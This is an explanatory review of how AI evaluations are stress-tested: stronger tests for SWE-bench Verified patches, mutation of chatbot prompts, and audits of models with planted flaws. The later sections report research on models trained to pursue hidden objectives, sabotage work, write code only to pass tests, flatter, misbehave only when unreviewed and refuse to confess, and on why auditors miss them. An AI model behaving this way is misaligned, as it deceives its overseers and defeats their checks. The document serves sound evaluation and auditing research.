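One mutant concerns Astropy, an astronomy library that reads files in which "NO" marks a missing value. A correct fix for the issue must accept the word in any mix of upper and lower case. The mutant accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passes the developers' tests because they use only the first two.

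Yu and colleagues ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones. The patches came from the top 30 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. Of these patches, 2,184 (19.8 per cent) failed the new tests, and 251 of the 500 tasks had at least one failing patch. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points. The leading entry, which combined the TRAE agent with ByteDance's Doubao model, dropped from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent and from first place to fifth. Sonar's agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet rose from eighth to second.

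All 30 entries changed places under SWE-ABS, but only 8.4 points had separated first from thirtieth, so small changes in score were enough to reorder them. UTBoost, an earlier method of adding tests, rejected only 105 of the same patches and still moved 24 entries. The rank correlation between the old and new leaderboards is more informative than the number of entries that moved. It was 0.98 for UTBoost and 0.82 for SWE-ABS.

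Most of the effect came from simply asking GPT-5 for more tests, which lowered scores by 10.3 points on average. Adding tests for lines that this first batch hadn't run increased the drop to 11.3 points, and using the mutants increased it to 14.6. The mutants therefore added more than three times as much to the drop as the extra coverage, which fits the earlier evidence that they can reveal gaps after coverage has stopped improving.

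Yu and colleagues also sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error. They attributed 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes, and only 7 to boundary or off-by-one errors. One of the boundary errors was in a patch for Sphinx, a documentation tool. The patch turned the valid Python expression `A[()]` into `A[]`, which is invalid.

### How PROBE uses program variants

Li and colleagues' tool, PROBE, starts with mutants, which they call program variants, and writes tests only for the gaps that the mutants reveal. It applies 32 fixed rules, such as replacing `>` with `>=`, to the functions that the reference patch changes, and uses GPT-5-mini to generate ten more variants per task. After filtering out duplicates and apparent equivalents, it runs the developers' tests on the rest.

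At least one variant survived on 385 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (77 per cent). The fixed rules produced survivors on 50 tasks and the model on 380. The model had an advantage because its prompt included the developers' tests and asked for errors likely to get past them. The 77 per cent is therefore the share of tasks with a gap that a model can find deliberately. Agents may make such mistakes by accident on fewer tasks.

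GPT-5-mini then writes tests to distinguish each survivor from the reference patch. PROBE keeps a test only if the reference passes it and at least one survivor fails it. The reference must also pass after PROBE rewrites it without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or replacing one kind of loop with another. Finally, a model screens out tests that seem to depend on how the reference works. The last two checks reduced 1,316 candidate tests to 1,014, which cover 211 tasks.

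The new tests rejected 329 patches from ten leading entries and lowered the entries' scores by 4.2 to 9.0 points. Three complete runs of the process each rejected between 312 and 353 patches, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual batch of tests.

Seven entries appear in both studies with the same original score:

| Entry | Original score (%) | With SWE-ABS tests | With PROBE tests |
|---|---|---|---|
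| TRAE with Doubao | 78.8 | 62.2 | 72.4 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4 | 65.4 | 71.4 |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8 | 63.8 | 69.4 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8 | 61.2 | 68.8 |
| ACoder | 76.4 | 61.8 | 69.0 |
| TRAE, earlier version | 75.2 | 58.0 | 66.2 |
| Harness AI | 74.8 | 60.4 | 67.8 |

The two sets of tests rank these entries in the same order except for TRAE with Doubao, which comes first with PROBE's tests and third with those from SWE-ABS. But the SWE-ABS scores are 6 to 10 points lower, so the studies agree much better on which agents are stronger than on how many patches are wrong. Some of the agreement may arise because both studies rely on the same reference patches and on OpenAI's models.

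### What counts as a wrong patch

Both studies count a patch as wrong if it passes the developers' tests but fails a new one, so the number of wrong patches they find depends on which new tests they allow. PROBE restricts its tests to the program's public functions and checks them against rewritten versions of the reference patch. SWE-ABS uses GPT-5 to loosen tests that are too specific and then adds a manual inspection.

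PROBE's rewriting check catches tests that depend on how the code is written, but it misses tests that demand an incidental output, which only the screening model could remove. In the `page_count` example, renaming variables or rearranging the code would leave the message "size is 0" unchanged, so the over-strict test would pass every time.

A patch that behaves differently from the reference isn't necessarily wrong. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) discusses PatchDiff, a tool that looks for such differences. Its developers inspected 77 suspicious patches and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

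One of the SWE-ABS examples is similarly debatable. A Django patch had to pass a database password to another program as text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. Patches from 25 agents don't, so they fail a new test that supplies a numeric password. Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, and the patches are wrong only if Django should accept such passwords.

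*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this uncertainty by starting from the task description. An AI agent lists the requirements, looks for any that a patch may violate and writes tests for them. The reference patch must pass each test, and a second agent must agree that the description requires the behaviour being tested. By this standard, 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts (34.4 per cent) on five benchmarks were wrong. This rate isn't directly comparable with the other two, because TestJack covers newer models and other benchmarks, and writes tests for individual attempts. The result still depends on a model's reading of the description.

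### When stronger tests reject correct patches

Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 with tests tied to the reference patch, despite the two steps meant to prevent this. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed while displaying certain data. The reference patch fixed the crash and also cut the displayed text to 42 characters. A new test enforced that limit, which does not appear in the issue.

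They revised or removed these tests before calculating the 2,184 rejections. Leaving out the 53 tasks altogether reduces the total to 1,683, or 15.2 per cent of the patches. About a tenth of the tasks therefore account for 501 rejections, nearly a quarter of the total. Agents may have made more mistakes on these tasks, but the inspection may also have missed an over-strict test, so 15.2 per cent is the more cautious estimate.

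Yu and colleagues describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6 per cent. Wu and colleagues point out that this is the share of tasks with faulty tests, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. They recommend measuring the share of wrong patches that the tests reject, which corresponds to a judge's sensitivity, and the share of correct patches that the tests accept, which is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. A mutation score covers only the first, and over-strict tests can raise it. For instance, the test that demands "size is 0" would detect any mutant that changed the message.

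Some evidence suggests that PROBE retains most correct patches. Two of its authors examined 66 of the 329 patches it rejected and judged all of them invalid, although they mention one ambiguous case elsewhere. If all 66 judgements are right, probably no more than about 18 of the rejected patches (5.5 per cent) were correct, which is few compared with the roughly 3,850 patches that had passed the original tests.

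*SWEPatchTest* (2026) runs model-written tests on pools of correct and incorrect patches. Wu and colleagues report that the best configuration produced tests that failed on the old code and passed on the reference patch for 59.3 per cent of tasks. The tests did this and also classified every sampled patch correctly for only 9.2 per cent of tasks. The benchmarks' official tests determined the patches' labels, so some labels may be wrong.

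### Over-strict tests in SWE-bench itself

The official tests can also reject correct patches. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent:

- In 35.5 per cent, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one task for the code checker Pylint had tests that import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions.
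- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked features missing from the description. The developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three issues at once. The task describes one of them, but the tests cover all three.
- The other 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous problems.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for its model. But they amount to about 82 flawed tasks, so at least 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed.

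Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol check every task for over-strict tests. Both models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23 per cent. On tasks with known answers, the two models had caught 89 per cent of the over-strict cases and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the others.

Claude Opus 5.5 then loosened the tests in the flagged tasks, and 61 per cent of about 2,200 previously failed patches passed. Counting these as correct would raise the top 30 scores by up to 12 points. Some of the patches may still be wrong, because looser tests let more errors through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests in tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29 per cent of the previously failed patches in those tasks also passed.

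SWE-bench Verified therefore accepts some wrong patches and rejects some correct ones, and these errors may not cancel out for a given agent. Over-strict tests also favor models trained on the reference patch. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had memorized it from Django's release notes.

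OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. Later that year, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of Pro's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Researchers still use Verified to study tests, but some product announcements no longer include it. The main results table in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (November 2026) compares eight models on five other benchmarks. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, any hidden requirements in its tests and a second score on a cleaned set of tasks.

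Some newer benchmarks check for both kinds of mistake before release. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents 100 tasks written by engineers. For each task, the reference solution must receive full marks, while the untouched code and a change that does nothing must receive zero. Nearly half the tasks also include alternative, lazy and deliberately deceptive patches that the grader must classify correctly.

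## Planting faults in the system to test the questions

Editing a finished answer tests only the grader. It cannot reveal that the suite is missing a kind of question, as the unit-conversion example in the first section showed. To find such a gap, an evaluator has to put a fault in the system that answers the questions, rerun the whole suite and check whether the results expose the fault.

### Where to put the fault

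The easiest place to plant a fault is the prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes for the model. *muteval* (Ugale, 2026), an open-source tool, deletes sentences from it, weakens words such as "must" and turns "don't" into "do". The tool first runs the suite on the unmodified system and gives no score if the suite fails. It then runs the suite on each degraded copy and reports the share of copies on which the suite fails.

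*llm-mutation*, a simpler tool, alters prompts with six fixed rules, such as deleting a requirement or widening the range of permitted topics. In its sample report, the suite caught five of seven changes. It missed the deletion of an instruction to send pricing questions to the sales team, so the tool suggests adding a question about what the enterprise plan costs. The tool rates the score of 71 per cent "marginal", the middle of five grades that run from "dangerous" to "strong". With only seven changes, though, the 95 per cent interval runs from 36 to 92 per cent, which spans all five grades.

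Evaluators can also plant faults in the material the model receives while it works. Half of the 22 operators in *muteval* remove, corrupt or rearrange retrieved documents or the results of software tools. For example, an evaluator could change a shop's returns page to allow 60 days instead of 30. A grader that checks replies only against the altered page would pass a reply that says 60 days, so it needs the true policy from another source.

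The third place to plant a fault is the model itself, which an evaluator can swap for a weaker one or train to have a particular flaw. Training takes much more work, but it can produce a flaw that appears only in certain conversations and that the model doesn't report.

There is some evidence that scores from degraded prompts reflect the quality of the questions. In *MILE*, Wei, Zhang and Sun (2024) altered the worked examples in classification prompts, for instance by mislabelling one. Test sets that drew equally on every category detected 67.6 per cent of the altered prompts on average, compared with 44.2 per cent for sets in which at least half the items came from one category. But a single changed answer counted as a detection, and the type of change that affected the most test items only reordered the examples. A model that changes its answer when examples are reordered is unstable,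 but reordering adds no error to detect. *muteval* excludes rewording and reordering of instructions from its score.

### Four deleted clauses

This is the prompt for a lamp shop's chatbot:

> You answer customers of an online lamp shop. Refuse refunds more than 30 days after delivery. Ask for the order number before you discuss an order. Send questions about trade prices to the sales team. Be polite.

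The suite has three questions. A customer whose lamp came 45 days ago asks for a refund, and the chatbot must refuse. Another asks where a parcel is, and the reply must deal with the delivery. The third asks which bulb fits a certain lamp, and the reply must name the right one. The evaluator deletes one instruction at a time:

| Deleted instruction | Effect on the answers | Result | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
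| Refuse late refunds | The chatbot offers a refund | Detected | |
| Ask for the order number | It promises delivery tomorrow without knowing which order | Missed | Weak grader |
| Send trade-price questions to sales | None | Missed | Missing question |
| Be polite | None | Missed | Equivalent mutant |

The last two rows look identical in the results. To tell them apart, the evaluator writes a question aimed at each deleted instruction and asks both versions of the chatbot. When asked for a price on 50 lamps, the original refers the customer to the sales team, while the altered version invents a discount, so that deletion was a real fault. Both versions reply courteously to a rude complaint. If several more attempts show no difference, the evaluator can treat that deletion as equivalent, since the chatbot is polite without being told.

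The suite has therefore detected one of three real faults, or 33 per cent. *muteval* would report a raw score of 25 per cent and an "effective score" of 50 per cent, which excludes every mutant that changed no output. The effective score is too high as a measure of the questions, because it excludes the trade-price fault as well as the harmless deletion. In the tool's own sample report, excluding 11 of 21 mutants raises the score from 33 to 70 per cent. The right figure depends on how many of the 11 are harmless, which can only be determined by adding more questions.

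Equivalents also occur when the planted flaw is an added instruction. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that generates test conversations for a named behaviour. The researchers used system prompts to give Claude models ten odd habits, and compared each altered model with the same model without the prompt. The tests told the two versions apart for nine habits. The tenth was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the unmodified model promoted itself about as much as the altered one.

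### Repeated runs and an unmodified baseline

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a suite may fail a degraded copy by chance. Suppose the unmodified chatbot has a 5 per cent chance of answering any question badly, and a suite of 20 questions fails if any answer is bad. The suite would fail the unmodified chatbot in 64 per cent of runs, and would fail a copy with a harmless edit just as often. Asking every question three times and taking the majority verdict reduces this to 14 per cent, and asking five times reduces it to 2 per cent.

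*muteval* applies the same majority rule to the original system and its degraded copies, and discounts a detection if the original sometimes produces the same output.

Majority voting hides faults that appear only some of the time. If a deleted instruction leads to a bad answer in 30 per cent of runs, a majority vote over five runs would catch it only 16 per cent of the time. Running the original and faulty versions many times and comparing how often each one fails works better for such faults. Gupta and colleagues found that scenarios which nearly always or almost never brought out a behaviour gave stable results, while those in between varied most between repetitions. Extra runs are most useful on these intermediate scenarios.

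### Audits of models with planted flaws

The most demanding tests of this kind use models that researchers have trained to misbehave. Most of these tests evaluate audits, in which an auditor looks for unwanted behaviour and makes up questions as they go. In one early auditing game at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of four human teams found the objective.

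In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), AI agents took the teams' place. A single agent found the objective in only 13 per cent of attempts, partly because it tended to fix on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Another agent held hundreds of test conversations at once and brought out 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read the transcripts to find them.

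In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set. They planted 14 flaws in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations, a bias towards Russia's interests and code written only to pass the tests. They trained four versions of the model with each flaw, two on example conversations and two on invented documents describing the flaw, and then trained all four not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and made at most ten guesses per attempt.

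| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Attempts that found the flaw |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many plain-text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that made the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many replies that the model had to complete from a given start | 51.6% |
| Summaries of test conversations held by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
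| A version of the model with its internal activity shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

These rates don't measure false alarms, because one correct guess out of ten counted as a success. They also depend heavily on how the models were trained. On average across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned the flaw from documents, and in 22.2 per cent on the hardest, which had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

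Many of the failures happened because the agent never provoked the flaw. One model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When a tool made the model write users' messages, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which showed the agent what to ask about. The agent then found the flaw in 29 of 32 attempts on two versions of this model. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar effect with a model that grew peppier as a conversation went on. When GPT-5 played the user, the flawed model scored only about 1 point above the normal one on a ten-point scale. With the same judge but other models playing the user, the gap was about 6 points.

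Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, made the trigger harder to guess. They trained five small models to misbehave, for example by leaving out safety warnings, only when the prompt said that nobody would review the replies. Ten standard techniques for drawing out hidden behaviour could not distinguish these models from sound ones. The researchers then trained every model briefly on open examples of the suspected flaw. When they limited this training to 5 per cent of the parameters, each flawed model picked up the behaviour more readily than its sound counterpart. The method can therefore suggest that a suite lacks a question, but it doesn't identify the prompt that triggers the flaw. It also requires examples of the suspected behaviour, and its error rates are unknown.

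In other cases the flaw appeared and the auditor misread it. Some summaries in *AuditBench* clearly described a model's growing enthusiasm, but agents labeled it sycophancy.

A final score can also hide a flaw. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. Its scores for single transcripts almost always detected the sabotage, but its overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because all five models misbehaved in minor ways. A researcher who read the highest-scoring transcripts correctly identified all five models within two hours. The study used only one auditor and five models, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

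### How trained-in flaws may differ from unplanned ones

Training a flaw into a model may leave other traces that make the flaw easier to find. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) examined smaller AuditBench models trained on invented documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4. When the prompt did not name PRISM-4, 15.2 per cent of their outputs still mentioned it or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 such outputs, 41 per cent had no connection with the request. About half of those also described the model's own hidden flaw as if it were a known fact, which lets an auditor find the flaw without provoking it.

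Arcadia Alignment also reports that planting flaws damaged the models' reasoning and their ability to follow instructions. This finding is less certain, because one of the AuditBench researchers replied that the team had trained the smaller models without reasoning, which probably explains the damage to it, and that the main results came from the Llama models. But the leaks do affect detection rates. Another commenter described a tool that looks for text to which the altered model assigns a much higher probability than a normal model does, and reported that it raised average detection on AuditBench to 73 per cent. The tool might do much worse on a flaw that arose by accident during ordinary training.

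Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) also conclude, in *The Model Organism Lottery*, that the training method strongly affects how easily researchers can interpret a planted flaw from a model's internal activity. Training a model not to confess its planted flaw can make that flaw harder to detect than an accidental one, since a model with an accidental flaw may have had no such training. The detection rate for planted flaws could therefore be higher or lower than the rate for accidental ones.

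### Telling a missing question from a weak grader

When a suite misses a planted fault, the evaluator should compare the faulty system's answers with the original's and have someone who knows about the fault read the ones that differ. If none of these answers shows the fault but the answer to a targeted question does, the suite needs that question. If an answer shows the fault and the grader passes it, the grader needs improving. If the grader flags it but the total score barely changes, as happened with two of the saboteurs, the problem is the scoring rule.

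Counting the first kind of miss separately splits the detection rate in two:

detection rate = share of faults provoked × share of provoked faults detected

Suppose an evaluator plants 40 real faults, the questions provoke 24 of them (60 per cent), and the suite detects 18 of those 24 (75 per cent). The overall detection rate is 18 out of 40, or 45 per cent. Even a perfect grader could not raise it above 60 per cent with these questions. Questions that provoked all 40 faults would raise it to about 75 per cent, if the grader did as well on the new answers as on the old ones.

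Planting errors in outputs can test whether the grader catches them. Before adding a trade-price question to a lamp shop's suite, the evaluator can take a correct reply, make a copy that includes an invented discount, and give both versions to the grader. If the grader passes the reply with the invented discount, adding the question won't be enough to catch that error.

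## Whether seeded errors stand in for real ones

Suppose judge A detects 90 per cent of a set of seeded errors and judge B detects 70 per cent. An evaluator might draw any of three conclusions about the errors that models make on their own:

| Claim | Example | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A catches more real errors than B | A grader that does better on seeded errors also does better on real ones |
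| Rate | A catches 90 per cent of real errors | Real errors are, on average, as easy to detect as seeded ones |
| Count | A has found 45 real errors, so the outputs contain about 50 | The rate holds for these particular outputs, and all 45 are genuine errors |

Each claim requires more to be true than the one above it. If A catches 60 per cent of real errors and B catches 40 per cent, the ranking is right but the rate is wrong. The count is also wrong, because catching 45 errors at a rate of 60 per cent implies a total of 75.

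### Mutation scores and real bugs

The best evidence on ranking comes from software. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues searched the histories of five open-source Java programs and found 1,179 changes that seemed to fix a bug. They kept the 357 bugs that a test could reproduce and whose fixes they could separate from unrelated changes. They then made about 230,000 mutants of the fixed programs.

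Developers who fix a bug usually add or strengthen a test that exposes it. Just and colleagues used these tests to build 480 pairs of test suites that differed only in the exposing test. The suite with that test catches a real bug that the other misses. It also detected more mutants in 362 of the pairs (75 per cent).

Part of this effect came from coverage. In 222 pairs, the exposing test also ran new lines of code and detected 28 additional mutants on average. In the other 258 pairs, where coverage stayed the same, adding the test increased the number of mutants detected in only 59 per cent of cases, usually by one to three. A suite can therefore gain the ability to catch a real bug with almost no change in its mutation score.

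For 95 of the 357 bugs, no exposing test detected any additional mutant. Just and colleagues read the fixes and concluded that stronger or new mutation operators could imitate 32 of these bugs, such as one where the code searched for the first full stop in a name instead of the last. They could not think of a suitable operator for the other 63, more than a sixth of all the bugs. In 37 of those, the developer had to change or rewrite a faulty algorithm.

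The researchers also compared 35,141 whole test suites written by automatic tools. For 194 bugs, some of these suites caught the bug and others didn't. For 182 of those bugs, the suites that caught the bug had significantly higher mutation scores, even when the researchers counted only mutants in code that both suites ran. Depending on the program, a suite that caught the bug had on average a 66 to 81 per cent chance of outscoring one that didn't.

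### How much suite size explains

Just and colleagues did not hold the number of tests constant, and a bigger suite tends to catch more mutants and more bugs. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues controlled for suite size in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018), using 231 of the same Java bugs and 68 bugs in C programs. For each bug, they drew 10,000 random suites from a large pool of tests. When the suites varied in size, the correlation between a suite's mutation score and whether it caught the bug was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of equal size, the correlation fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20.

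A second analysis of the same data was more favourable. Papadakis and colleagues took the top tenth of suites by mutation score at each size and compared them with random suites. The high-scoring suites were significantly more likely to catch the bug for 138 of the Java bugs and 59 of the C bugs. The average improvement was 11 percentage points in Java and 46 in C.

The low correlations are partly due to the ceiling described earlier for bugs that almost every suite catches. In their 2020 paper on suite size, Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a bug in the Closure compiler. The pool for this bug has 6,068 tests, of which 23 catch it. A random suite made up of a tenth of the pool has a 90 per cent chance of leaving out any one of those 23 tests, so the chance that it catches the bug is about

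1 − 0.9²³ ≈ 0.91

At that rate, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.56. For 15 per cent of the Java bugs, the limit at that size is below 0.1. The correlations at fixed size therefore understate the relationship, though these figures alone don't show by how much. The comparison of high-scoring and random suites doesn't have this problem. It supports using mutation scores to tell a strong suite from an average one, but not drawing strong conclusions from a small difference between two suites of the same size.

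Papadakis and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to mutants unrelated to the bug. They rated each mutant from 0 to 1 by how closely its detection coincided with detection of the real bug. Half of the Java bugs had at least one mutant rated 0.9 or higher, but only about 1 per cent of all mutants were rated above 0.5. The few relevant mutants barely affect an overall score that counts all mutants equally.

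Mutants that resemble real bugs more closely should reduce this problem. Wang and colleagues, who built SMART, used the same kind of measure to compare each mutant with the real bug in the same method. SMART's mutants averaged 0.38, compared with 0.26 for the earlier prompt with six fixed examples and 0.10 for LLMorpheus.

### Whether the detection rates match

In one well-known case, test suites detected mutants and real faults at almost the same rate. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, studied Space, a program of about 5,900 lines from the European Space Agency with 38 known real faults. Across 5,000 random suites of 100 tests each, the median detection rate was 75 per cent for mutants and 76 per cent for real faults.

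The rates matched less closely for individual suites, ranging from 65 to 82 per cent for mutants and from 53 to 97 per cent for real faults. Just and colleagues add that Namin and Kakarla later studied the same program with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between the two rates. Both results come from one program, which is too little evidence for a general rule.

Andrews and colleagues also tested seven smaller programs with faults that engineers had planted by hand. The average suite detected these faults 6 to 34 percentage points less often than it detected mutants of the same programs. This is probably because the researchers who first assembled the programs had discarded 38 per cent of the proposed faults because too many tests caught them, and only 18 per cent as too hard to detect.

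Whoever chooses the errors can therefore raise or lower the detection rate. The choice also affects LLM judges, which in one study described earlier scored up to 40 points lower on errors written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 than on errors written by GPT-4o. At most one of those two rates can equal the rate on real errors, and possibly neither does.

An evaluator who knows what kinds of error a model makes can at least correct for the mix:

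estimated real rate = sum over error types of (share of real errors × detection rate on seeded errors of that type)

Suppose a judge detects 90 per cent of seeded arithmetic errors and 40 per cent of seeded omissions. A test set with equal numbers of each gives a detection rate of 65 per cent. If four-fifths of the model's real errors are omissions, the estimate falls to 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40, or 50 per cent. Even that estimate is too high if real omissions are harder to notice than seeded ones, or if the model also makes a kind of error that nobody seeded and the judge rarely catches.

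### What carries over to prose

The warning about suite size applies differently to LLM judges. In these software studies, every suite passes the correct program, so a bigger suite catches more errors without raising false alarms. Studies of LLM judges need to control for strictness instead, and paired discrimination largely does this.

Just as mutation operators could not imitate some bugs, small edits cannot imitate an answer that misreads the question from the start. A mutation score based on small edits is therefore little evidence of whether a judge would catch such answers.

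A mutation tool can change almost every line of a program, producing thousands of mutants, and a few of them will probably behave like any given bug. Tests of LLM judges typically use only a few hundred or a few thousand seeded errors, spread over many unrelated questions, so their designers have to make up for the smaller number by choosing error types deliberately.

The paired design of Just and colleagues would transfer well to rubrics. An evaluator could take real errors that a rubric missed, add a criterion that catches each one, and check whether the rubric then detects more of the seeded errors. If it often does not, the seeded set lacks errors of the kind the rubric was missing.

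### Four judges at a programming contest

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (Amin, Watanobe and colleagues, 2026) tested the same four judges on real failures and on seeded ones. Fifteen people used AI tools to attempt 13 new problems from the final of a programming contest at the University of Aizu in Japan. They submitted 517 programs, and the contest's hidden tests accepted 158. Of the 359 rejected programs, 192 gave a wrong answer, 147 were too slow and 20 did not compile.

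Each judge read the problem and the program and estimated the probability that the contest would accept the program. The AUROC for real submissions measures how well these estimates separate accepted programs from rejected ones.

For the seeded test, the researchers took 134 accepted programs and applied four operators wherever they fitted:

| Operator | Effect | Mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Store a large whole number in a smaller type | Fails only when the number no longer fits | 97 |
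| Swap `<` and `<=` at a boundary | Mishandles the boundary value | 91 |
| End a loop one step early | Skips the last item | 71 |
| Change a plus to a minus | Gives a wrong result on almost every input | 89 |

The researchers ended up with 348 defects. They also made 207 harmless edits, of which 134 added a comment and 73 changed `i++` to `++i` in a loop header, where the two do the same thing.

The seeded AUROC is the chance that a defect lowered the judge's probability by more than a harmless edit did. Amin and colleagues counted a program as flagged if the probability fell by more than 0.05. In their main analysis, they left out every mutant whose original program the judge had given a probability below 0.5, because the judge was already wrong about the original. That left 1,507 of the 2,220 judgments.

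| Judge | AUROC, real submissions, with extra context | AUROC, real submissions, same input as seeded test | AUROC, seeded defects | Defects flagged | Harmless edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 76% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 78% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 56% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 69% | 1% |

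On real submissions, Claude scored 0.70 and Gemini 0.77, with overlapping confidence intervals. On seeded defects, Claude scored 0.84 and Gemini 0.75, and the intervals did not overlap. Amin and colleagues conclude from this contrast that predicting real verdicts and reacting to a defect are separate abilities.

That comparison mixes two kinds of input, though. When the judges scored 0.70 and 0.77, they could also see extracts from the participants' conversations with their AI tools. In the seeded test they saw only the problem and the program. Given only the problem and the program, Claude scored 0.62 on real submissions and Gemini 0.73. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives Gemini's lead of 0.11 a 95 per cent interval from 0.02 to 0.20. The judges' ranking may therefore differ between the two tests, with Gemini better on real failures and Claude better on seeded ones.

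The reversal is not certain, because there were only 13 problems. When Amin and colleagues resampled whole problems instead of each person's attempts at a problem, their intervals became about 1.8 times as wide on average. If the interval for Gemini's lead widened by that much, it would include zero.

The full ranking of the judges is also weak evidence either way. On matched inputs, scores on real errors and scores on seeded errors put four of the six pairs of judges in the same order, but two random rankings of four judges would agree on at least four pairs 38 per cent of the time.

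### Whether the contest result counts against seeding

The two tests covered different errors. The contest rejected 41 per cent of the failed programs for being too slow, and none of the four operators is designed to make a program slow. A judge could be good at noticing a reversed sign but poor at estimating a program's running time.

The two tests also made different comparisons. The seeded test compares each program with its own original, so it doesn't matter whether the judge is generally too harsh on some problems or programming styles. On real submissions, the judge has to rank programs by different people on different problems. The pooled score can hide a failure on a single problem. On one of the 13 problems, Gemini's AUROC was 0.06, which means it almost always gave rejected programs a higher probability of being correct than accepted ones.

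Excluding the originals that a judge had misjudged widens the gap further. GPT-5.2 often failed to recognise correct work, giving 75 of the 134 accepted programs a probability below 0.5, yet it had the highest score in the main seeded analysis. When the researchers included every mutant, DeepSeek came first with 0.82 and Gemini was still last with 0.74.

Some of the seeded defects may also be harmless. Amin and colleagues could not run the mutants against the contest's tests, which are private, and 35 of the defects are in conditions where the change may have no effect. Such equivalent mutants would lower all four scores. They are less likely to explain why Claude scored higher than Gemini, since both judges were given the same mutants, although the exclusion rule meant that each judge's score came from a different subset.

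Seeding may therefore still be a good test of whether a judge notices that a correct program has become wrong. But the result counts against using that test to choose a judge for another job. An evaluator who preferred Claude to Gemini because of its results on seeded defects would have had no grounds to expect Claude to predict contest verdicts better.

The contest also gives some evidence of how far real failures are from correct work. The median revision between consecutive attempts at a problem changed about half of the program's text. Among people who eventually solved a problem, only 6 per cent of their other attempts scored above 0.8 for similarity to their first accepted program, where 1 means identical. People and their AI tools may rewrite more than they need to, in which case these figures would exaggerate the distance. Even so, they suggest that many real failures in this contest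 were more than one small edit away from a correct program.

### Seeded and natural errors in model outputs

The evidence does not show that seeded errors are consistently easier or harder to detect than natural ones. In the contest, three of the four judges had a higher AUROC on seeded defects than on real submissions, by 0.02 to 0.22, while DeepSeek's was 0.05 lower. In OpenAI's work on CriticGPT, by contrast, the bugs that contractors planted were harder to spot than ChatGPT's own. Both comparisons are imperfect, because the contest used different calculations for the two kinds of error and OpenAI's comparison included only natural bugs that human raters had already caught.

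For prose, the direction is even less clear because tests of graders often use only seeded errors. Gharsallah and colleagues, for example, used their four levels of error to test judges on answers to 100 questions from Google searches. The rank correlation between error level and score, where −1 is perfect, was −0.86 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.70 for Prometheus 2, a small model trained for judging. Llama therefore tracked the seeded errors better, but the experiment included no natural errors, so we can't tell whether it would also judge those better.

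In summarisation, the material for directly comparing seeded and real errors already exists. Gharsallah and colleagues mention SummEval and FRANK, two collections of summaries that people have assessed for factual consistency. An evaluator could test the same graders on the inconsistent summaries and on consistent ones with a seeded error, then compare the detection rates for each error type.

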